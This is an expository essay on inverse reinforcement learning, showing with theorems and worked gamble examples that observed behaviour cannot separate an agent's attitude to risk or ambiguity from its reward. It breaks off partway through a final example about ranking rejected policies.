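# Why behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's risk attitude from its reward

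## Policies, rewards and attitudes to uncertainty

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer writes down a reward (a number for each thing that can happen) and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer has the behaviour and looks for the reward behind it. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they already had to deal with degeneracy, their term for the fact that many rewards fit the same observed behaviour.

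People want to infer rewards from behaviour because rewards are often hard to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Most people can demonstrate these tasks, but almost nobody can write down a reward for them. The largest published application they know of is from Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Economists, who call the same problem dynamic discrete choice, want the reward and not just a summary of past behaviour because a reward carries over to new circumstances. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records hold little evidence of what buyers would do under a lower tax, but a model of what buyers want can still be used to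 predict it.

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards turn into behaviour. A household that pays more for fire insurance than it loses to fire on average may dislike risk, distrust the published odds of a fire, or value the house well above its sale price. An observer who sees only the premium cannot tell which of these explains the purchase.

### Decision problems, planners and decompositions

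Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For a mouse in a maze, the states are the squares, the actions are steps in four directions, and the transition function gives the probability that each step succeeds. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the mouse got there. The reward function $R(s, a)$ assigns a reward to each action in each state, such as a positive amount for getting the cheese and perhaps a small penalty for each step. The environment is everything in this description except the reward function.

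A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation. An agent that follows a policy goes through some course of events, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In an uncertain environment the same policy brings different returns on different occasions, so "as much reward as possible" does not yet settle what the agent should do. The textbook answer is to maximise the average return. Bellman's equation, the central tool for finding the best policy, puts it in terms of the value $V(s)$ of being in a state:

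$$V(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big)$$

The best action is the one that attains the maximum. The equation includes the future only as an average of the values of the next states, so an agent that plans by it ignores how widely those values spread around their average.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as a function $p$ that maps a reward $R$ to a policy, $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes everything about the agent except its reward, such as its skill, biases and attitude to uncertainty. (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, call the same object a behaviour model.) A pair $(p, R)$ that produces the observed policy is a decomposition of that policy and is compatible with it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the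 observer has perfect knowledge of both the policy and the environment. The observer can already predict every action, so more observation of that policy cannot resolve any remaining doubt about the reward.

Most published methods fix the planner in advance. Some assume that the agent acts optimally. Others assume "Boltzmann rationality", in which the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, so better actions are more likely but mistakes still happen. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that both assumptions describe an agent that cares about average return. If the real agent is cautious, these methods can represent that caution only in the reward.

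### Known odds and unknown odds

People can be cautious about at least two kinds of uncertainty. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel knows the odds and faces risk. Someone who draws from an urn of red and black balls without knowing the proportions faces ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys decision theorists' models of ambiguous beliefs, which no single probability distribution expresses. A person can be relaxed about roulette and still refuse to bet on the urn, so risk attitude and ambiguity attitude are separate traits. Here, "uncertainty attitude" covers both.

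Each attitude corresponds to a planner. Let $P$ be the nominal model, the single probability model that the observer takes to describe the environment, and let $\mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}$ be the average over the courses of events that policy $\pi$ produces if $P$ is true. A risk-neutral planner maximises expected return:

$$p_{\text{neutral}}(R) = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[G]$$

An expected-utility planner first passes the return through an increasing function $U$, the utility:

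$$p_{U}(R) = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[U(G)]$$

A robust planner (also "maxmin") has a model set $\mathcal{Q}$, containing every model that the agent regards as possible, and judges each policy by the model in which it does worst:

$$p_{\mathcal{Q}}(R) = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q,\pi}[G]$$

The shape of $U$ encodes the risk attitude. If $U$ is a straight line, the planner is risk-neutral. If it is concave, each further unit of return adds less than the one before, so the agent gives up some average return for less variation. If it is convex, the agent seeks variation. Lazzati and Metelli prove that $U$ makes no difference in a deterministic environment, because an increasing function preserves the ranking of returns that are known for certain. Similarly, the robust planner becomes risk-neutral if the model set contains only the nominal model, because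 the minimum is then taken over a single model. An agent can also combine the two attitudes by maximising the worst-case value of $\mathbb{E}[U(G)]$. Softer robust rules, such as multiplier preferences, penalise unlikely models without excluding them.

A risk-averse agent's policy may have to depend on the history as well as the present state. Lazzati and Metelli describe a choice between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays 150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned 1,000 euros and to play safe if they have earned nothing, so the sensible action depends on past winnings even though the choice is the same. One can always include the history in the state, but this greatly increases the number of states.

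Infra-Bayesian agents, in their basic form, are robust planners in this sense. Diffractor and Vanessa proposed the theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* for agents whose environment matches none of their hypotheses, where ordinary Bayesian learning loses its guarantees. Vanessa Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the agent holds a convex set of probability distributions (one that contains all mixtures of its members) and maximises the minimum expected value over the set, as if an adversary chose the distribution. She rejects averaging over the set because that leads back to an ordinary prior, whereas the minimum gives the agent a lower bound on its expected value in any environment in the set. The full theory adds an update rule, designed so that a plan that looks best today still looks best after the observations come in,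 and it handles environments that react to the agent's policy.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first proof of concept, limited to repeated one-shot decisions with finitely many outcomes. In one test, the agent chose between two slot-machine arms whose probability of winning could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second. It pulled the second arm every time because that arm's lowest possible probability of winning was higher. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the same ranges would also pull the second arm.

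Another test compared the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian agent that knew what percentage of worlds were "risky", meaning that the better-paying arm carried a chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the two agents had the same rate of catastrophes (4%) and the same median regret, which is the shortfall against the best possible policy. When only 1% were risky, median regret was 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 0.4 for the Bayesian one. Whether a difference in attitude to uncertainty shows up in behaviour therefore depends on the environments in which the agents are tested.

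### One safe choice and three readings

A much smaller example shows the central problem. An agent can take a safe action that pays 4 or a gamble that pays 10 or 0, each with probability one half under the nominal model. It takes the safe action. The gamble pays 5 on average, so a risk-neutral agent whose reward equals the payoff would have gambled. The choice rules out that combination of reward and risk attitude, but many others are still consistent with it.

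The agent may be averse to risk. Suppose its reward is the payoff and its utility is the square root of that reward. Then the safe action has utility $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and the gamble has expected utility $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$, so the agent chooses the safe action.

The agent may instead distrust the odds. Suppose again that its reward is the payoff, but that it uses a robust planner, which judges each action by its worst case over win probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. The gamble's worst case is $0.3 \times 10 = 3$, and the safe action gives a certain 4, so the agent chooses the safe action. It is not averse to risk itself, and it would gamble if a reliable source told it that the odds were even.

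The remaining possibility is that the agent is risk-neutral and wants the prize less than the observer supposes. If it values this win at 6, perhaps because it owes the other 4 to somebody, the gamble is worth $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 = 3$, and the safe action is still worth 4.

All three pairs of planner and reward are compatible with the policy "play safe", and so are many others. The same choice follows from any positive exponent below about 0.76 in a utility of the form $U(x) = x^a$, from any model set that includes a win probability below 0.4, and from any value of the win below 8. The observed choice rules out some explanations within each family, but it gives the observer no reason to prefer one family to another.

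In a single decision, utility and reward are interchangeable, so a risk-neutral agent whose reward is the square root of each payoff would compute the same 2 and 1.58 as the agent with square-root utility. Over several steps, the two agents' valuations differ because $U$ applies to the total payoff while a reward applies to each step. Without discounting, two safe payments of 4 are worth $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ to the agent with square-root utility and $2 + 2 = 4$ to the agent with square-root rewards.

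### Milder kinds of non-uniqueness

Even an observer who knows that the agent is risk-neutral cannot fully determine its reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divide this older problem into a representational part and an experimental part.

Representational non-uniqueness arises mostly because the scale and zero point of a reward function are arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every reward, doesn't change how an agent that maximises expected return behaves in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include rewards that are constant everywhere. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent between all policies and may follow any of them, so no experiment can rule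 out such a reward.

They regard this kind of non-uniqueness as superficial. It is for a risk-neutral agent, but which reward changes are harmless depends on the planner. If we add 100 to every payoff in the gamble example, the robust agent and the risk-neutral agent still play safe. The agent with square-root utility now gambles, because $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sqrt{110} + \sqrt{100}) \approx 10.24$ is greater than $\sqrt{104} \approx 10.20$.

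Experimental non-uniqueness comes from observing the agent in too few environments. If the agent is optimal and risk-neutral, each observed policy gives the observer a set of linear inequalities, which require that no available action would have done better than the one the agent took. Every reward that satisfies them is consistent with the observed behaviour. A policy from another environment adds further inequalities and may rule out some of the remaining rewards. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the transition probabilities freely can remove all the experimental non-uniqueness this way, to any desired precision, with a number of environments that grows only logarithmically.

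In the gamble, suppose the rewards for losing and for the safe payment are fixed at 0 and 4, and the experimenter varies the odds. A risk-neutral agent that values the win at 6 starts to gamble when the win probability passes two thirds, because $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 6 = 4$. The experimenter can therefore find the value of the win by dividing 4 by the probability at which the agent switches. This calculation is valid only for a risk-neutral agent. The agent with square-root utility has a reward of 10 for winning and switches at a probability of about 0.63, so the same calculation would wrongly give 6.3. Amin and Singh's guarantee assumes an agent that maximises expected return. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and prove that every reward is compatible with the observed policy when the planner is also unknown.

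## The theorem that a policy does not determine its planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann state the theorem for a very large class of planners. Any function from rewards to policies counts, however odd, and rewards may take any values between −1 and 1. Their Theorem 1 has two halves:

- For every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$.
- For every planner $p$ and every policy $\pi$ that $p$ can produce from some reward, there is a reward $R$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

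To prove the first half, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives; then $p(R) = \pi$. The second half follows directly from the meaning of "can produce". Armstrong and Mindermann call both proofs trivial, and they are, but the first half means that an observer who assumes nothing about the planner cannot rule out any reward. For the agent that chose a sure 4 over an even chance of 10 or 0, this includes a reward under which it wants to lose the gamble.

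It is tempting to reply that a planner that ignores its reward isn't planning, and to exclude such planners. A small count, which is not in the paper, shows that this doesn't help. Suppose there are three candidate rewards and two policies, "play safe" and "gamble". A planner assigns one policy to each reward, so there are $2^3 = 8$ planners, and for each reward exactly four of them return "play safe". Without the two planners that ignore the reward, three remain for each reward. An observer who starts out with equal confidence in all the planners therefore learns nothing about the reward from seeing the agent play safe. Armstrong and Mindermann put the general point in terms of the likelihood of the policy given a reward:

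$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

This sum has no value until the observer supplies $P(p)$, a prior over planners, and observation of the policy cannot supply it.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that presses one button over and over. When an outsider flips a switch, the agent changes to a second button, and another flip changes it back. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the switch coerces it into pressing the second. Perhaps it wants to press the second and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or perhaps it is rational throughout, and the switch changes which button it enjoys. Armstrong assumes the observer knows the agent's full algorithm, and all three readings still fit.

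Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is-ought problem. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, locates the problem at the end of section 3.1.1 of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, the source of the claim that nobody can deduce an "ought" from an "is". Here behaviour is the "is", the reward is the "ought", and an assumption about the planner has to connect them. The parallel is a bit loose, since what somebody wants is arguably a fact about that person, but it works better for the idea of a mistake. Whether an action is a success or a mistake depends on the reward, and a complete list of someone's actions doesn't include the reward.

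### Three degenerate decompositions

Theorem 1 guarantees that compatible pairs exist for every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three particular pairs that fit any policy $\pi$.

The first pairs the indifferent planner $p_\pi$, which returns $\pi$ for every reward, with a reward of zero everywhere, so the agent has no preferences.

The second uses a greedy planner, which looks only at the immediate reward and takes the action with the most of it: $p_g(R)(s) = \arg\max_a R(s,a)$. The matching reward pays for conformity to the observed policy:

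$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In each state the observed action pays 1 and everything else pays 0, so the greedy planner takes the observed action.

The third pair negates both the planner and the reward of the second. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward $-R_\pi$ is −1 for the observed action and 0 for any other. The two minus signs cancel, so the pair produces $\pi$ again.

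In the gamble example, these are an agent that plays safe out of pure habit, an agent that loves playing safe and doesn't care about money, and an agent that hates playing safe and always does what it hates most. Few people would believe any of these descriptions of a real person. The pairs matter because a short program can build each of them from the policy, which undermines the hope that simplicity will single out the sensible explanation. They also matter because the last two rewards are exact opposites, so a helper who acts on the wrong one could do great harm.

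### Planners that differ only in their attitude to uncertainty

Someone who asks whether an agent is cautious or has unusual wants considers far fewer planners than Theorem 1 allows, because they assume that the agent pursues its reward and ask only how it weighs uncertain returns. Armstrong and Mindermann do not treat this restricted class of planners, so the results for it below are new derivations from their definitions, unless another source is named.

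Let an outcome be one complete specification of how every chance event turns out. A reasonable minimum requirement for the class is that the agent never chooses an option if another available option has a higher return in every outcome. Chen and Luo (2009), in *Rationalizability in general settings*, call this condition strong monotonicity and list many models of choice that satisfy it, including expected utility and the maxmin rule of robust planners. The condition excludes the indifferent planner, which would follow $\pi$ even if an alternative had a higher return in every outcome, and the anti-greedy planner, which seeks low reward.

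The reward $R_\pi$ survives, and it works for far more than the greedy planner. Armstrong and Mindermann remark in a footnote that the observed policy collects the highest possible reward under $R_\pi$. Suppose that an agent with this reward stands in some state and compares the observed action with any other:

$$\text{follow } \pi:\quad 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{deviate now:}\quad \text{at most } 0 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$$

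The agent that follows $\pi$ receives 1 at every step, however chance falls. The agent that deviates loses 1 immediately and can never make it up, because no later step pays more than 1. Deviation is therefore worse by at least 1 in every outcome. The comparison involves no probabilities and no utility function, so a risk-neutral agent, a risk-averse agent and a robust agent all follow $\pi$. (If a deviation could prolong the task, an agent might accept one 0 now to collect extra 1s later. A reward of 0 for the observed action and −1 for every other action closes that loophole.)

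So every policy is compatible with every risk attitude in the class. In the terms of Theorem 1's second half, each of these planners can produce every policy. An observer convinced that an agent is risk-neutral can keep that view whatever the agent does, and so can one convinced that it is extremely cautious.

Ties arise only if the agent ranks whole policies from the start instead of choosing afresh in each state. Two policies that differ only in states the agent can never reach then earn the same return, and the planner needs some rule for choosing between them. If the agent might reach the state, the answer depends on its attitude:

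- For an expected-utility agent with a strictly increasing utility, a deviation counts as a loss if the nominal model gives the state any positive probability.
- For a robust agent, it is enough that one model in the model set does so, because that model drags down the worst case.
- For an optimist, who judges policies by the best model in the set, there is a tie if even one model says that the state will never come up.
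- An agent whose utility stops rising above some level of return may also be indifferent, because it already has enough.

The boundary condition excludes some rules that people might call risk attitudes. Suppose an agent scores each policy by its average return plus three times the variance. It makes two decisions, with a coin toss between them and no discounting, and the observed policy earns 2 for certain under $R_\pi$. A policy that deviates at the second decision only if the coin lands tails earns 2 on heads and 1 on tails. Its average is 1.5 and its variance is 0.25, so it scores 2.25, and the agent prefers it to the observed policy, which scores 2. The agent would also prefer it to a certain 2.1, which is more than the policy earns on either toss. $R_\pi$ therefore does not guarantee that this agent follows the observed policy.

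A more serious objection to $R_\pi$ is that it rewards the action itself and not anything the action brings about. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, a commenter suggests catching biases by looking for dominated choices. A person trades tokens A and E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A, and so ends up with one E fewer. If the same person later gives up an A for ten Es, then Es must be worth something to them, and the round of trades looks like a mistake. The commenter concedes that this assumes people value only the tokens and not the act of trading. $R_\pi$ violates that assumption. An observer can exclude $R_\pi$ by insisting that rewards depend only on what the agent ends up holding, but the observer has to assume this restriction because the trades don't reveal it.

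### Rewards that no attitude can explain

The first half of Theorem 1 does not hold under the restriction. Suppose the gamble instead pays 3 or 0, the safe action still pays 4, and the agent gambles. If its reward were the payoff, it would be giving up 4 for at most 3. No combination of increasing utility and win probabilities can explain this choice, because even a certain win pays only 3, and every increasing utility ranks 4 above 3. The observer can therefore rule out this reward for every attitude in the class, whereas under Theorem 1 it remains possible when paired with a planner that gambles regardless of the reward.

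This assumes that the agent knows which payoffs can follow which action. If its model set may contain a model in which the safe action leads to 0, gambling for 3 makes sense again, and the observer is again uncertain.

The agent's choice also gives the observer only limited information about the reward. If the prize rises from 3 to 5, an agent with the risk-loving utility $U(x) = x^4$ values the gamble at $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 625 = 312.5$ and the safe payment at 256, so it gambles. Leaving exact ties aside, the observer can rule out only rewards that make the safe payment better than both results of the gamble if the agent gambles, and only rewards that make it worse than both if the agent plays safe. Over several steps, the comparison is between whole returns, since an action with a poor immediate reward may lead to better rewards later.

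Dominance is the only limit for the widest class of preferences that respects strong monotonicity. Chen and Luo observe that an option is best for some preference in this class if and only if no other single option has a strictly higher payoff in every outcome. The preference they use scores each option by its smallest lead over the chosen option across all outcomes. The chosen option scores 0, and another option scores above 0 only if its payoff is higher in every outcome. This construction is clever but suspicious, because it writes the observed choice into the planner much as the indifferent planner does. Chen and Luo add that most models in the literature do not include such preferences.

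With more familiar attitudes, some undominated choices still need explaining. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, work through this example:

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 |

Neither of the other options beats the middle one in both states. Still, a risk-neutral agent with a single probability model never takes it, because either the top or the bottom option pays at least 1/2 on average, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the states. With utility $x^{1/\theta}$, the middle option becomes best under some belief once $\theta$ reaches $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$. Battigalli and colleagues prove more generally that greater risk aversion or greater ambiguity aversion enlarges the set of actions that are best under at least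 one belief. Weinstein, in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, independently found the same for risk aversion in games, where the set grows only up to a limit. An observer who assumes a more cautious agent can therefore rule out fewer combinations of choice and reward.

The result on ambiguity holds for a smooth family of attitudes but fails at the robust extreme. Battigalli and colleagues add a fourth option that pays 2/7 in state 1 and 6/7 in state 2. An agent that is risk-neutral and ambiguity-neutral takes it at even odds, since it pays 4/7 on average. A robust agent never takes it if the agent has only two models available, each assigning probability 1 to a different state. If the agent considers both models possible, it prefers the guaranteed 1/3 to the fourth option's minimum of 2/7. If it considers only one possible, it takes the option that pays 1 in that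 model's state.

If the fourth option yields 1/3 instead of 2/7 in state 1, its worst case equals that of the middle option. The robust agent is then indifferent and may take the middle option, although the fourth is never worse and is sometimes better. The limit therefore has to be "worse in every outcome", because a robust agent may still choose an option that is worse in some outcomes and equal in the rest.

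Two changes to the setting make the limit tighter. The first lets the agent toss a coin. Choosing top or bottom with equal probability gives an average payoff of 1/2 in both states, so a robust agent that evaluates the toss by its average no longer takes the middle option. Chen and Luo prove that when such mixing is available, some robust agent could make a given choice if and only if some expected-utility agent could. An observer who knows the payoffs but not the agent's beliefs then can't tell from a single choice which kind of agent made it.

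The other change is to let the agent know and trust the odds. Suppose two lotteries offer the same prize, one with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.5. An expected-utility agent that wants the prize won't choose the first over the second, even though the first might win when the second loses. An agent that distrusts the second lottery's odds still could. Economists say that the second lottery first-order stochastically dominates the first. In *Dominance and Optimality*, Cheng and Börgers (2023) treat this kind of dominance and strict dominance as special cases of one definition, and prove that under certain assumptions every undominated choice is optimal in some situation.

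### Reversing the sign of the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy, so is $(-p, -R)$. For a robust planner, the definition $-p(R) = p(-R)$ gives the following, where $G$ is the return under the reward that the planner receives:

$$-p_{\mathcal{Q}}(R) = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q,\pi}[-G] = \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q,\pi}[G]$$

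Maximising the worst case of a reward is the same as minimising the best case of its negative. In the original gamble, with win probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, the robust agent plays safe because the safe action gives 4 and the gamble's worst case is 3. Negating the reward changes these values to −4 and −3, so an agent that minimises the best case also plays safe.

The flipped agent tries to minimise its own reward. It would choose a certain reward of 1 over a certain reward of 2, so strong monotonicity excludes it. The sign flip works for every planner-reward pair only if the observer allows planners that minimise reward.

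Even without such planners, the negated reward can fit a particular choice. If the same robust agent maximises the negated payoffs as usual, the gamble has a worst case of −7 and the safe action pays −4, so the agent plays safe. It therefore avoids the gamble whether it is rewarded for gaining money or for losing it. A risk-neutral agent, however, gambles for the original payoffs (5 against 4) and plays safe for the negated ones (−5 against −4).

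Under the dominance limit, an observer can rule out the negated reward if the chosen option beats some alternative in every outcome under the original reward, because after negation it loses to that alternative in every outcome. For example, an agent that takes a sure 4 over a gamble for 3 or 0 cannot be maximising the negated payoff, but one that takes a sure 4 over a gamble for 10 or 0 might be.

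## Translating between robust and risk-neutral agents, and where it fails

The reward $R_\pi$, given to an agent for doing what it already does, makes every policy consistent with every risk attitude, but it is unrelated to money or anything else the agent might plausibly want. For robust agents, a less artificial construction subtracts one term from the original reward. This term measures how much the agent's doubts about the model lower its valuation at each step. A risk-neutral agent with the new reward then behaves exactly like the robust agent with the original one.

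### The translated reward

The construction applies to agents that keep a separate set of possible probabilities for each action in each state. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes an adversary who picks the worst probabilities independently for each state and action. Researchers call such a model set (s,a)-rectangular.

Let $\mathcal{Q}_{s,a}$ be the set for action $a$ in state $s$. Let $V(s)$ be the best worst-case return that the agent can secure from state $s$, and let $q(s,a)$ be its worst-case return if it takes action $a$ first and plans as well as possible afterwards (textbooks call this a Q-value). These values satisfy a robust version of Bellman's equation:

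$$q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \max_a q(s,a)$$

The robust equation differs from the ordinary one only in replacing the nominal average over next states with the worst average. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that, for a fixed policy and a rectangular set, the robust values are the only solution of such an equation. The same reasoning covers the best policy.

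Now define the translated reward by taking the robust value of each action and subtracting what a risk-neutral agent would expect from the next state:

$$R'(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]$$

Suppose a risk-neutral agent with reward $R'$ plans under the nominal model $P$. Its values $V'$ must satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation, so try $V' = V$:

$$\max_a \Big( q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')] \Big) = \max_a q(s,a) = V(s)$$

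The two expectations cancel, so $V$ is a solution. The solution is unique when $\gamma$ is below 1, so the risk-neutral agent assigns the same value as the robust agent to every state and every action. The two agents therefore have the same best actions, including any ties.

Substituting the robust equation for $q$ gives a more readable form:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \gamma \Big( \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')] - \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[V(s')] \Big)$$

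The term after the minus sign penalizes exposure to model error. It is zero if the agent trusts the nominal model for that action. It is also zero if all possible next states are equally good, because then a wrong probability does no harm. For an action with two possible next states whose probabilities may be off by up to $\delta$ in either direction, the penalty is $\gamma\delta$ times the difference in value between the two states.

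The penalty can be negative if the nominal model lies outside the agent's model set. Suppose an agent puts its chance of winning 10 between 0.6 and 0.8, while the observer puts it at 0.5. The agent's worst-case expected reward is 6 and the observer's expected reward is 5, so the agent acts like a risk-neutral agent that shares the observer's model but gets an extra reward of 1 for gambling.

### A fee of 2 on gambling

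In the original gamble, the nominal average is 5 and the robust agent's worst case is 3, so the penalty without discounting is 2. The safe action always gives a reward of 4 and has no penalty.

A risk-neutral agent that wants money but pays a fee of 2 whenever it gambles values the gamble at $5 - 2 = 3$ and the safe action at 4, so it plays safe. The robust agent assigns the same two values. The fee could be an entrance charge or a dislike of gambling. If the agent pays only when it wins, the fee has to be 4 to average 2. This is the agent that values the win at 6 because it owes the other 4 to somebody.

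Moving the fee onto the prize works here because only one action can win it. Suppose the agent can also bet on a coin that it trusts completely, for the same prize at the same even odds. The robust agent values that bet at 5 and the distrusted gamble at 3. A risk-neutral agent whose reward depends only on the money it ends up with must value these bets equally, since they give it the same chance of the same prize. To reproduce the robust agent's preference, the reward has to depend on which bet the agent takes. An observer who refuses on principle to consider rewards for actions can reject this translation for the same reason that they could reject $R_\pi$.

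In longer problems, the penalty on an early action depends on what the robust agent would do later. Suppose the agent first has to travel to the casino and gets nothing if it fails to arrive. The nominal probability of arriving is 0.9, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. On arrival the agent will play safe, so arriving is worth 4. The trip has a nominal value of 3.6 and a worst case of 3.2, so the penalty is 0.4. An observer who valued arrival at 5, as if the agent were going to gamble, would calculate a penalty of 0.5 and get the reward wrong. Penalties calculated for one environment therefore need not fit another.

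### From risk-neutral to robust

The same steps work in the opposite direction. Start with a risk-neutral agent that has reward $R$ and values $V$ under the nominal model. To make a robust planner reproduce its policy, add the term instead of subtracting it:

$$R''(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \Big( \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')] - \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[V(s')] \Big)$$

The penalty has become a bonus just large enough to offset the robust agent's pessimism. A risk-neutral agent that wants money takes the original gamble because 5 is more than 4. A robust agent with the same model set as before also takes it if gambling earns a bonus of 2, which raises its worst case from 3 to 5. An agent that appears risk-neutral may therefore be a robust agent that gets extra reward for gambling.

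Translating a robust agent into a risk-neutral one and back again returns the original reward, because $V$ is the same throughout and the two terms cancel. Nothing in the algebra requires either agent to be risk-neutral, either. To pass from one robust planner to another, the observer adds the discounted difference between their worst-case averages. Many other planners that value the future step by step allow the same move. An observer who suspects that an agent is partly pessimistic and partly averse to gambling can therefore mix the explanations in any proportion:

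| Win probabilities the agent allows for | Worst case of the gamble | Reward for the act of gambling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 2 | +1 | 3 |

Every row describes an agent that values the gamble at 3 and plays safe.

### Any values will do

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, arrived at the same formula for a different kind of agent. Their agent earns a bonus for spreading its choices over several actions, which makes it "entropy-regularised". It takes every action with some positive probability and better actions more often. Cao and colleagues prove that for any such policy $\bar\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward makes $\bar\pi$ the best policy and $v$ its value function:

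$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \bar\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{P}[v(s')]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. For this agent, the first two terms add up to the value of the action, so the reward is again the value of the action minus the discounted nominal value of what follows.

To prove that the reward produces the values $v$, Cao and colleagues look at the gap between the agent's true value and $v$ in each state. Bellman's equation implies that the largest gap is at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it cannot be positive, and that the smallest gap is at least $\gamma$ times itself, so it cannot be negative. Every gap is therefore zero.

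They also give a count that explains why $v$ can be chosen freely. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 rewards. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state. The observer can see how an agent ranks its actions within a state, but not how much it values being in that state.

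The observer gets the robust translation by filling in the free numbers with a robust agent's values. They get the reward $R_\pi$ by setting $v = 1/(1-\gamma)$ in every state and giving each unobserved action a value that is lower by 1. Subtracting $\gamma v$ then leaves a reward of 1 for the observed action and 0 for the others. So the natural-looking robust translation and the artificial reward for conformity, $R_\pi$, belong to the same family, and the policy does not favour either.

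The translation also works for some agents that make mistakes, although the derivation assumes perfect planning. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents that are both robust and entropy-regularised. They prove that for (s,a)-rectangular sets, a robust Bellman equation still holds and has a single solution, and the agent's choice probabilities depend on its worst-case action values in the usual exponential way. An observer can therefore put those values into the formula of Cao and colleagues and obtain a risk-neutral agent that makes the same mistakes equally often.

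### Matching a policy and matching a ranking

The translated reward reproduces the robust agent's behaviour but does not generally preserve the agent's ranking of the policies it rejects.

Suppose the agent has to take part in a draw, which it wins with a nominal probability of one half and a possible probability of 0.3 to 0.7. Whether it wins or loses, it is then offered 10, which it can take or leave. The best policy is obviously to take the money in both cases. Consider three worse ones:

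- Take the money only after winning. The robust agent values this at 3.
- Take the money only after losing. This is also worth 3, since the probability of losing may be as low as 0.3.
- Toss a fair coin each time to decide whether to take it. This is worth 5, because the draw no longer matters.

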